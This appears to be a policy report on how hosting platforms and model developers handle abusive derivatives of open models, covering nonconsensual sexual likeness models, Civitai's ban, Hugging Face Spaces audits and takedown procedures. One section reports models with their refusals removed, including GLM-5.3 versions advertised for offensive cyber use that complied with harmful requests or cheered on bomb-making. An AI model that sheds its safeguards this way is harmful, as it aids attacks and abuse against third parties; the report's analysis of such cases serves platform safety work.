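A platform can judge a model by what its maker intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) compare these with the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. They think intention is the easiest for a platform to assess, because a model's title and description often reveal it. Finding out how people use a model, or what it could do, takes staff, monitoring and expertise. Hugging Face's rules as of August 2023 mixed these standards, banning some content for what it was "designed" to do and some for how people used it.

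The best place to start when deciding whether to refuse a fine-tuned model is what it was intended to do, with exceptions for abilities harmful enough to justify refusal on their own. A ban on every model that could produce abusive images would cover nearly every capable image model, and waiting for proof of misuse would mean acting only after somebody has been hurt.

It also helps to ask what a derivative adds to its base model, which is easiest to tell with an adapter. An adapter for Afro hair textures adds the ability to depict them, while one that puts a named woman in sexual poses adds only the means to abuse her.

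### Likeness models and adult models

The clearest case for refusal is a model made to generate sexual images of a named person. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 619 of the 15,349 derivatives in their sample as openly sexual, and 257 of those also depicted an identifiable person, usually an adult performer. A performer's consent to appear in an adult film doesn't extend to whatever images strangers want to generate. A platform should refuse such a model without waiting for a complaint, unless the maker can show that the person agreed to this use.

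Likeness models with no sexual label are harder to judge, and there are many more of them. The same sample contained about 1,820 models of identifiable people with nothing sexual in the name. Some have innocent purposes. Kang and colleagues interviewed a hobbyist who makes memes of football players for fans and thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair. However, users can combine a likeness model with a general adult model to make NCII, even if neither model's maker intended it. Memes also can't explain much of the demand. Of the 100 most downloaded models with Civitai's celebrity tag, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man.

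Requiring consent for any photorealistic model of a living person, and judging cartoons and caricatures by their purpose, works better than looking for bad intentions, which the uploader may not have or may hide. The football fan would lose something under this rule, but without it the player would have no say over a tool that can put him in an unlimited number of believable pictures. Civitai's ban on all models of real people is easier to enforce, though it also stops people from sharing models of themselves.

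The remaining 362 openly sexual models depicted nobody identifiable. Adults can lawfully make and enjoy such material in many countries, so a platform that allows adult content has no reason to refuse these models merely for being sexual. It should still ask where the training images came from, because a model can exploit real people even if its output resembles none of them. Gorwa and Veale recount a 2023 investigation by 404 Media that found people had trained many pornographic models on Civitai with images scraped from Reddit without consent, including pictures that amateurs had posted of themselves.

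The main exception to judging a model by its maker's intention concerns children. A platform should refuse a model made for adult content if, as released, it produces sexual images of children, whatever its maker intended. Kang and colleagues showed their interviewees guidelines, based on Civitai's, that advise makers to leave minors out of the training data for any model that can generate sexual content. Twelve of the 19 hobbyists agreed that platforms must prohibit models capable of serious harm. The other seven had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they couldn't be sure that their own models were safe. They knew little about how their base models had been trained and couldn't control what users did with the finished models.

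### Models with their refusals removed

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and other people publish versions that no longer refuse them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

In early October, Hugging Face took down one of them, a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber use. The same maker's other GLM-5.3 version without refusals stayed up. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A third version also stayed up, although its makers, who were not behind the other two, described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity". They said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers,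 which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The second version could stay under that wording, because a model that answers everything may not have been designed for attacks. The case for keeping the third version is much weaker.

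Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models were a "natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but Woodward distinguished this from handing the result to everyone. Anthropic found that the underlying model, GLM-5.3, could write a working exploit for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) reports that the ethicist Catherine Flick doubts that the benefits of such models outweigh the risks, and that she points out that nobody can control a model once it is out. Some models also encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the US counterterrorism centre NCITE, described to WYSU (2026) a "bubbly persona" that congratulated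 users on the idea of building a bomb.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replies that the process only turns a model into an "answering machine" and that most demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward accepts that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. Police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

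Hugging Face has its own reason to sympathise with people who want models that refuse less. When an autonomous AI system broke into the company's network in July 2026, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but this did not work (Boudier, 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack*). SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the models' guardrails had blocked the requests. The company then switched to Z.AI's own release of GLM 5.2, so the incident is a better argument for open weights than for removing refusals.

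Calling a model "offensive" isn't enough to justify refusing it either, because companies pay security testers to attack their systems, and the testers need tools that work. In 2021, GitHub removed code in which a researcher demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email software that hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers objected because publishing such code after a fix is normal practice. Gorwa and Veale note that GitHub's final policy was narrower than its first draft and focused on people using its servers to deliver malware during active attacks.

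A platform should refuse to host a language model that its maker advertises for attacking other people's systems or producing ransomware. It shouldn't reject a model just because the model doesn't refuse requests, at least if the model's abilities are modest. If the model is as capable as GLM-5.3, the platform has good reason to make people apply for access, since a researcher can wait a day for approval and one successful attack could do a lot of harm. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, also wants a middle course between complete control by developers and models with almost no limits, and proposes studying ways to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

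### What each method can detect

A rule about purpose works only if someone can recognise the models it covers. Each of the usual methods has a large gap:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Names, tags and descriptions | Models that makers openly advertise for abuse | Coded names and false descriptions |
| Sample images | Models with openly abusive examples | Models with harmless examples |
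| Declared base model | Derivatives of a base with known problems | False or missing declarations; the maker's purpose |
| Exact file matching | Unchanged copies of files already refused | New models and altered copies |
| Behavioural tests | Abilities that the maker didn't mention | The maker's purpose; abilities that need a coded word |

Names and descriptions are easy to search, but uploaders write them and can word them to avoid detection, for example by naming a model after the character an actress plays instead of the actress. Hawkins and colleagues also found descriptions that discouraged sexual use without mentioning any measure to prevent it. A platform shouldn't treat such a disclaimer as evidence of good intentions.

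Checking sample images has the same weakness. In late 2023 Civitai ran every uploaded image through an automated classifier. It also promised that a person would review new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a minor, but it relied on uploaders to mark their own models. Hawkins and colleagues later found that a likeness model did not strictly break the site's rules as long as the pictures advertising it weren't explicit.

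In exact file matching, a platform computes a cryptographic hash of each upload and compares it with the hashes of files already refused. This method almost never misjudges whether two files are identical, and it works well against people who re-upload the same file. After Civitai's ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 likeness models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. With a list of hashes from Civitai, Hugging Face could have caught every unchanged copy.

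Only behavioural tests can check what a model does, rather than what its maker says about it. A tester gives the model a fixed set of requests and examines the results. This can reveal that a supposedly ordinary portrait model produces nudes, but it doesn't reveal the model's purpose, because a general adult model would produce them too. Some makers tie a person's likeness to a code word, and a tester who doesn't know the word may see nothing unusual. Casper and colleagues add that testing thousands of models is expensive, especially if the tester also wants to know what each could do after further fine-tuning.

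There are also ethical limits on testing, because checking whether a model can make sexual images of a particular woman means making sexual images of her. For likeness models, the tester can generate only images of the person in ordinary clothes and check whether the face is hers or his, since under a consent rule the platform doesn't need to know more than that. For CSAM, testers need legal authority or a method that generates no images.

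### Why a good test still needs people

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 uploads, of which 1% are abusive. Its test catches 90% of the abusive models and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flagged models, or 31%, are abusive. The test rarely flags a harmless model, but there are 99 harmless models for every abusive one, so it still flags many harmless models. If the platform deleted every flagged model, it would remove more than two harmless models for each abusive one.

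The platform can improve on this by applying the test where abuse is more common. Suppose 5,000 of the uploads are realistic models of people and 10% of these are abusive. The same test would flag 540 of them, of which 450 (83%) would be abusive. A second test on the flagged models would also help, but less than one might expect, because a model disguised well enough to pass one test has a fair chance of passing the other.

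So people have to review the models that the test flags. At ten minutes each, 2,880 models would take one person 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. That is manageable for a large platform but difficult for a small one.

Reviewers need to find out the things the test couldn't show, mainly the maker's purpose and whether the person depicted consented. They can read the description alongside the account's other uploads, ask where the training images came from, and request proof of consent. If someone has posted forty models of different women and can't show that any of them consented, reviewers can refuse the models even if the word "nude" doesn't appear on the page. Reviewers should instead pass suspected CSAM to an organisation that can lawfully examine it.

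A flagged likeness model should stay offline until a reviewer decides whether to allow it. If the test was wrong, its maker loses a few days, whereas the person depicted can't get back copies that strangers have already downloaded. The platform should tell the maker which rule the model broke and let them reply, because 1,980 people in the example did nothing wrong. The people Kang and colleagues interviewed complained that existing rules were vague and wanted to know which training images were acceptable.

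The 100 abusive models that the test missed make up about one in a thousand of the unflagged uploads, so a reviewer checking at random would have to look at about 1,000 uploads to find one. Reports from victims, hotlines and releasers are a much better way to find them.

### Which model descends from which

A developer can report abusive derivatives of its model only if it can identify them. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to name the models and datasets they used, but someone who has made a model for abuse has little reason to be truthful.

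The weights provide better evidence. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models are related or were trained independently. Comparing two models takes little compute, but tracing the ancestry of every model on a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. A releaser would need far fewer, since it only has to compare suspicious models with its own.

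An adapter's dimensions must match those of the base model's weight matrices, so they often identify the model family. They don't necessarily identify the exact version, because many derivatives of the same base have matrices of the same size.

Current methods for tracing a model's origin work poorly on models made by merging several others and on models trained to imitate another model's output. People can also try to hide where a model came from. Some developers hope to solve this with watermarks, hidden signals that would identify a model or its output, but fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model can make the watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing or identifying models in the technical documents of 16 popular open-weight models and model families, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Wan.

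Good records would help honest makers as well as investigators. Two hobbyists interviewed by Kang and colleagues test other people's models before building on them, and one had come across harmful models that way. If a platform refuses a model, it could use a record of the model's descendants to find others that contain it. But a shared ancestor doesn't show that two models have the same purpose, since the Afro hair model and the abusive one may both come from Stable Diffusion.

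### What the releaser can do

The releaser has the most control over its own services. If it sells fine-tuning, it can see a customer's training images before the derivative exists, which no hosting platform can do. It can refuse to train a photorealistic model of someone who hasn't consented, and refuse to run an abusive adapter that a customer made elsewhere. It should also check the derivatives it promotes in community galleries and social media posts, because a link can send thousands of people to a model and is easy to remove.

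A developer that reports a derivative to a hosting platform should include a link to the derivative, the name of its base model, evidence of what it was made for and the rule it breaks.

It can also state in its licence what people may not do with the model, though this achieves little if nobody enforces it. The makers of one popular face-swapping program on GitHub wrote that it was not for "inappropriate content". Gorwa and Veale report that contributors clearly understood that people would misuse it, and that some worked on it from anonymous accounts.

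Hugging Face has enforced a use restriction in a licence at least once. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibits illegal, religious and political activities. Hugging Face published a partly redacted removal request, dated 22 August, but Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether it came from the software's developers, a government or somebody else. Another model, named after Winnie the Pooh, disappeared without any published request.

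In this case, a licence led to the removal of a derivative without anyone going to court, which is encouraging. But the model may well have been satire, which many countries protect. Hugging Face's policy covers breaches of any "applicable License", and the company has no closed list of licences it will enforce, so a developer's political preferences could become grounds for removal. In 2021, GitHub received a complaint based on Chinese law about similar voice models, and it seems to have left many of them available outside China.

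A releaser that wants its licence to help victims should prohibit NCII and CSAM by name and avoid vague terms such as "unethical". It can also require people to accept the licence before they download the model. Gorwa and Veale explain that courts generally give more weight to terms someone has actively accepted than to terms that only appear on a page. Hugging Face can collect contact details at the same time, but it did not verify them when Gorwa and Veale wrote, so suing an anonymous uploader would still be difficult. For most releasers, the licence will be more useful for supporting a complaint to the platform than for suing.

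Z.AI probably couldn't have used its licence against the offensive version of GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the terms as close to the MIT licence, apart from one clause that applies above 10 billion dollars, and the MIT licence doesn't restrict what people use software for. Z.AI could still have reported the model under Hugging Face's content policy, as anyone could.

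## What should hosting platforms do, and what do they need from developers?

A developer that finds an abusive version of its model on someone else's site can report it, but only the site can take it down. Civitai, Hugging Face and GitHub have each removed some models or programs for making sexual images of real people, usually after journalists or users complained, and all three have had trouble with copies.

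### Civitai's rules on real people

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. According to Gorwa and Veale, when users asked about its legal responsibilities, staff replied that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". By August 2023 the site hosted tens of thousands of models and drew an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month, but the company reportedly had fewer than ten employees that year.

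Some users wanted more rules. On a large forum for Stable Diffusion, one complained about models that seemed to depict underage girls. In mid-2023 Civitai published detailed policies, which allowed images of real people only if their clothes would satisfy a "conservative high school dress code". That November it extended its rules to every image people generated on the site, whether or not they posted it.

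These rules covered pictures, so anyone who downloaded a model of a real person could ignore the clothing requirements. Civitai also seemed reluctant to ban people who broke the rules, and mostly removed their models instead. One user wrote that they had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model they had liked, in case the company took them down.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai lost its card processor the same month. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for the virtual currency used to generate images.

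Journalists had been documenting the problem since 2023, but payment companies probably had more influence because Civitai needed card payments to run its business. Gorwa and Veale had suggested that people might target the income of sites that refused to moderate. Financial pressure is a crude way to make policy, though, because a payment company may want to avoid all pornography, even when everyone in it consented, and has no particular reason to consult victims or model developers.

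Civitai told uploaders that they would have "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Some users had started organising copies earlier in May, when the company first mentioned changes under pressure from payment processors, and the ban sped up their work. By July, a chat group with hundreds of members was finding removed models and putting them on Hugging Face. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

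Giving uploaders notice was fair, since some may have had no other copy of their work. But Civitai could have stopped public downloads on the day it announced the ban and let each uploader retrieve only their own files. People who had saved models earlier would still have had them, but nobody could have used the notice period to collect more.

### The copies on Hugging Face

The people who uploaded the copies gave them bland names, so a visitor to Hugging Face couldn't tell whom a model depicted, or even that it depicted anyone. 404 Media could identify the copies because Wagner and Cetinić, the researchers who had collected data from Civitai, shared a list of the deleted models with each file's hash. Civitai used the same hashes to keep track of its models, so it could have sent Hugging Face such a list. At 32 bytes each, all 50,000 hashes would fit in a 1.6-megabyte file. Nothing suggests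 that Civitai offered a list or that Hugging Face asked for one.

Hugging Face could argue that many of the copies didn't break its rules. Its policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, but it doesn't prohibit models just for depicting real people. Two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, which somebody might want for satire. That argument doesn't work for models that people had openly labelled as pornographic.

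Hugging Face did not reply when 404 Media asked about the models in July 2025. The AI news site Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that the models were still up more than a week later. It also found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of famous women. One was for sexual images of an actress in which she looked like a teenager. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so someone must have uploaded it before Civitai announced its ban.

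A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited the reporters to flag any they knew of. The spokesperson didn't answer when the reporters asked whether the company was looking for such models itself. The reporters sent the links, and by 24 July Hugging Face had removed only some of the models. It had not banned the accounts behind them, and a brief search turned up many more models from the same people.

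The site had the same problem eleven months later. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that one user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Their file names showed that they were meant for a model that people use mainly for pornography. By then, Hugging Face had removed the model of the young-looking actress and some or all of the content from the accounts in the earlier article, but most of those accounts still existed. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

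Hugging Face seems to have dealt with the links it received but done little to look for others. Checking the uploaders' accounts would have been much more efficient, because a few users had uploaded much of the material, as was also the case on Civitai.

### GitHub's earlier experience

GitHub, which mainly hosts software, faced a similar problem years earlier. In 2018 it apparently required people to log in to download a popular face-swapping program. It dropped this restriction the following year. Logging in is easy, so the restriction was unlikely to stop determined abusers, though it might have discouraged casual visitors.

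GitHub was stricter with DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images from photographs of women. After its creator took it offline in 2019, other people reconstructed the model and posted versions on GitHub. GitHub quickly removed them when users complained. Its guidelines at the time prohibited pornographic posts but did not clearly cover software for making pornography. By August 2023, GitHub had broader wording that covered anything "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse", yet Gorwa and Veale found that several imitations of DeepNude were still available there that autumn. GitHub had removed such programs under a weaker rule in 2019, so the wording can't have been the main obstacle to removing them.

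GitHub has also removed something it should have kept. In October 2020, the American record companies' trade association demanded that it take down youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos. GitHub complied, but restored it after a public outcry and legal advice that the program did not illegally bypass copy protection. GitHub then set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such demands. From June 2021 to September 2023, it offered to connect developers with legal help in more than forty similar cases.

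The maker of an obscure image model and a woman whose likeness someone has copied both depend on the platform having a procedure that works without publicity. Neither can count on the public outcry that the maker of a popular program can expect if a platform removes it by mistake.

### Demos that run on Hugging Face's computers

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything. When a Space runs on Hugging Face's own computers, the company could check requests and refuse to return an abusive image, as the operator of any application could.

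Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited Hugging Face Spaces for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks. They first had a language model look for safeguards in the source code of those that produce images or videos. Only 3% checked the finished image before showing it, usually with Stable Diffusion's safety filter. None checked the user's request or the uploaded photograph. A senator's letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, puts the number of Spaces examined at nearly 500, so about 15 had this check.

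The language model may have misread some of the code, and a Space could rely on a check that isn't in its code, such as a refusal built into the model. The researchers therefore also tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and the same plain request to undress her. Seven complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. We can't infer much about the site's less prominent editors from nine models, but newcomers were most likely to try these nine.

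To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which they did not advertise as sexual. They recorded requests for a week and returned an error message every time, so they never produced an image. After removing duplicates they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which they classified with another language model. They reported the results as percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers:

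| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Undressing or sexualising a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Only 292 requests were for ordinary edits, such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph. The requests also involved few recognisable people, even though the models that users copied from Civitai mostly depicted celebrities. Someone who wants to abuse a classmate or a colleague doesn't need an adapter trained on images of her if an image editor will accept a single photograph.

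Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum for Spaces like these, since nothing about theirs invited sexual requests. But the figure could be too high, because a person who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would count separately. The researchers didn't record accounts, so they can't say how many people made the 1,081 requests. They checked the language model's labels by hand for only some of the requests and couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. The results show that people often try to use image-editing Spaces for abuse, but not how often they do so on Hugging Face as a whole.

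Even so, filtering requests would probably be much easier than filtering uploaded models, because abuse seems to be much more common among requests. Suppose a filter caught 90% of abusive requests and wrongly blocked 2% of the others. Among these 1,081 requests, it would catch about 590 of the 655 that sought to undress or sexualise someone, and wrongly block about 9 of the other 426. Nearly 99% of the requests it blocked would be abusive.

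### Hugging Face's response and its pending sale

Bouchaud and Semenzin gave Hugging Face their findings before publication and incorporated some of its comments. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

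That may be true of a single filter for everything, because each Space is a separate program and may handle requests in its own way. But Hugging Face could test Spaces from the outside, as the researchers did. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce NCII. The nonprofit ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could pause those Spaces until their authors added an output check, and retest them whenever the code changed. It could also include such a check in the standard code for image Spaces, so that authors who didn't want it would have to remove it.

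Two days after the audit came out, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had found that could make NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked what had prevented it from filtering requests, how someone depicted in a fake image could report the tool that made it, and how the company divided responsibility between itself, the author of a Space and the developer of the model. She asked for a reply by 20 August, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published one.

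France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Australia's online safety regulator has also taken action over Hugging Face.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised that the platform would remain open to models from every developer. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report covered by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia had not completed the purchase by early December and was aiming to complete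 it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

By June 2026, Hugging Face's revenue was running at $100 million a year, which makes it harder to believe that it can't afford enough moderators. Nvidia could pay for far more. But Nvidia also releases models, including the Cosmos video models, so it would be judging complaints about versions of both its own and its competitors' models. Other developers would have good reason to want published rules and an appeals process that Nvidia's model teams can't influence.

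### What to do when a report comes in

The developer of the base model and the platform that hosts the derivative should agree on a procedure before they need it. They could divide the work like this:

| Step | Developer of the base model | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Sends the link with evidence of the derivative's purpose | Has staff who read reports every day, including reports from victims |
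| 2. Preserve evidence | Notes the address, date, description and file hash | Keeps the file, page and account records where the public can't reach them |
| 3. Suspend | Stops running or promoting the derivative on its own services | Stops downloads and pauses any Space that uses it |
| 4. Trace | Identifies the base model and looks for related derivatives | Searches for identical files, descendants and the account's other uploads |
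| 5. Inform others | Warns other platforms that host its model | Sends them the hash and the reason for the suspension |
| 6. Allow an appeal | Supplies evidence but leaves the decision to the platform | Tells the maker which rule applies and has a second person review the case |
| 7. Publish figures | Publishes how many reports it sent and what came of them | Publishes how many models it suspended, removed and restored, and how fast |

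A victim should be able to start this procedure without first finding the developer, and the platform should not reveal the victim's identity to the uploader. Complaining can make matters worse. When an artist objected to a model that imitated his style, Civitai staff emailed him that they would hold a contest to make more such models. They later called the email a "snarky retort". It would be much crueller to respond that way to a woman who had complained about a sexual model of herself.

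Preserving evidence matters because the victim may need the page's description, sample images and link to the account for a police report or a lawsuit, and deleting the page can destroy them. The developer should send the address of suspected CSAM to a hotline, and should not download the material as proof. Bouchaud and Semenzin deliberately recorded nothing about their users, which was right for a research project but left them unable to identify anyone behind the 53 requests targeting minors. A platform that finds such requests should report them and keep the account records.

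A hosting platform should suspend a model at once, before reviewing it, if a report includes reasonable evidence that the model sexualises a child or makes sexual images of a real person. Suspending a harmless model by mistake does much less harm than leaving an abusive one up. Suppose people download a model ten times a day and a review takes two days. If the platform suspends a harmless model, about 20 people have to wait. If it leaves an abusive model up, about 20 more people get copies that nobody can take back, or 80 if the review takes eight days. When thousands of people depend on a general base model, however, someone should look at the evidence before suspending it, preferably on the same day, because anyone could otherwise shut down a competitor's product with a false report.

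Platforms most need developers' help with tracing. A developer can compare a suspicious derivative with every version of its own model, and can publish the hashes of its official files so that platforms can immediately check whether an upload is an unaltered copy. Developers should also give platforms a contact who answers urgent questions. For Spaces, the developer could supply a tested output check with the model so that hundreds of authors don't have to build their own.

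Warning other platforms would have made the biggest difference after Civitai's ban, because Hugging Face could then have held matching uploads for review. Developers are well placed to pass on these warnings because competing platforms often host the same base model. But a shared list can also spread mistakes, so each platform should make its own decision, and a platform that restores a model after an appeal should tell everyone who received the original warning.

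Publishing figures lets outsiders see whether the procedure works. GitHub publishes the full text of takedown requests from governments. Hugging Face has a public list of the requests it receives from governments and companies, which had ten entries in November 2023. That list doesn't show how it handles reports from victims and other users. The most useful figure would be the median time from a report to a suspension. The platform should also publish how many copies it found by searching and how many accounts it closed, since a high number of removals could mean that it keeps deleting the same models.

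The procedure broke down at different points in each of these cases:

| Case | Step that failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub and DeepNude, from 2019 | Trace | GitHub removed versions that users had flagged, but imitations were available four years later |
| GitHub and youtube-dl, 2020 | Appeal | The program came back only after a public outcry |
| Civitai's ban, May 2025 | Suspend; inform others | Users copied models during the notice period, and Hugging Face apparently had no list to check uploads against |
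| Models of real people on Hugging Face, July 2025 | Suspend; trace | Models stayed up for more than a week after a press report, and later removals covered only some of the links |
| Models of politicians on Hugging Face, June 2026 | Trace | Openly labelled models were still available a year after similar ones had made the news |
| Spaces on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Publish figures | The company doesn't appear to have said how many unsafe Spaces it found or removed |

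Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face was just as uneven in October 2026, when it removed one model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones up without explaining why. In all of these cases, journalists, researchers or users drew attention to the abusive models and Spaces. The published accounts hardly mention the developers of the base models, who could have run the same searches as the journalists.

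### What the makers of models want from platforms

Most people who make and share models have no interest in abuse, and platforms need their cooperation. The 19 hobbyists whom Kang and colleagues interviewed generally supported rules against explicit harm. They also wanted platforms to recognise the original work they put into their models and protect their ownership of them, which platforms' safety policies rarely address. They judged what was acceptable more by their communities' norms than by official policy, and often relied on feedback from users of their models.

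Twelve of the 19 hobbyists shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six shared them nowhere else. The researchers recruited partly through Discord, so the proportion among all hobbyists may be lower. Still, a platform that removes models without explanation could drive more of the honest makers into private groups, where neither the platform nor the base model's developer would see what they share. Some makers value those groups because they feel less exposed there than on a large public site.

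Platforms have good reason to explain their decisions properly and to let model makers appeal without publishing their names. Under US copyright law, someone who contests a takedown has to identify themselves, and Gorwa and Veale point out that anonymous developers may prefer to lose their work rather than do so. A platform that runs its own appeals can be more flexible. If a model reproduces a real person's likeness, the platform needs a way to contact the maker and proof that the person agreed, but it doesn't have to make either public.

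Platforms could also use hobbyists' desire for recognition to get better records of where models come from. Kang and colleagues found that makers used tools for crediting a model's sources to build their own reputations as well as to be transparent. If a platform displayed a model's ancestors and descendants as a record of who contributed what, honest makers would have a reason to keep it accurate. Abusers would still leave the record blank or lie, but moderators would have fewer models of unknown origin to investigate.

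## Can a safer new release make up for the first one?

A developer can also release a new model that is harder to misuse and hope that people switch to it. Stability AI tried this in November 2022, three months after the first Stable Diffusion, when it released version 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, thought a developer had to leave out either children or explicit images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his chat message: "You can't have children and NSFW [sexually explicit] content in an open model."

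The new model was much worse at making explicit images, but many people who wanted such images kept using the old one.

### What the counts on Civitai show

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images and explicit derivatives of the older versions (1.x) and the newer ones (2.x). The numbers of ordinary derivatives in this table are worked out from the ratios they reported:

| | 1.x | 2.x | 1.x compared with 2.x |
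|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit image results | At least 179,345 | 128 | 1,401 times as many |
| Explicit derivatives | 37,075 | 186 | 199 times as many |
| Ordinary derivatives | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 81 times as many |
| Explicit derivatives per ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | About 2.5 times as high |

Kamachee and colleagues call this a success story for data filtering, but most of the gap in explicit derivatives in the first two rows exists because 2.x was less popular and people made far fewer derivatives of any kind from it. About one in three derivatives of 1.x was explicit, compared with one in six for 2.x, which is still a real difference but far smaller than 199 to 1.

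The filter's true effect could be larger than this. Dividing by the number of ordinary derivatives leaves out any effect the filter had by making the new model less popular, and one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't generate explicit content. We also can't correct the image results this way without a count of ordinary images.

But anyone who wanted to make an explicit derivative could start from 1.x, which could already generate nudity. If 1.x had not existed, more people would presumably have fine-tuned 2.x. The counts therefore show which of two free models people preferred for explicit material, most of which may have been lawful, but not how much abuse a filtered model would prevent if it were the only one available.

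### What else had changed

Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, which turns the words of a request into numbers the rest of the model can use. Version 1.x used an encoder from OpenAI, and 2.0 used one from LAION. According to Mostaque, OpenAI's training data had included many celebrities and artists, while LAION's had not. Version 2.0 was therefore worse at depicting famous people by name, regardless of the filter. A model that can't produce a recognisable image of an actress is less useful for making NCII of her, even if it can draw nudes. The Civitai counts don't separate the effect of the new encoder from that of the filter.

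The filter removed many harmless pictures too. It used a detector that estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe, and the model card published by Microsoft gives a cut-off of 0.1 and calls it "conservative". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) admits that the filter drastically reduced the number of people in the data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. After users complained, the company loosened the filter, trained 2.0 further and released the result as 2.1, within weeks of releasing 2.0. It said the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. The counts for 2.x cover both versions, so they don't isolate the effect of the stricter filter.

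Some users objected to any filter. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and Mostaque reminded critics that they could train explicit content back in. Most people could more easily keep using version 1.5, which had come out only a month before 2.0 and was still popular when Runway removed it in 2024.

### Filtering the training data of language models

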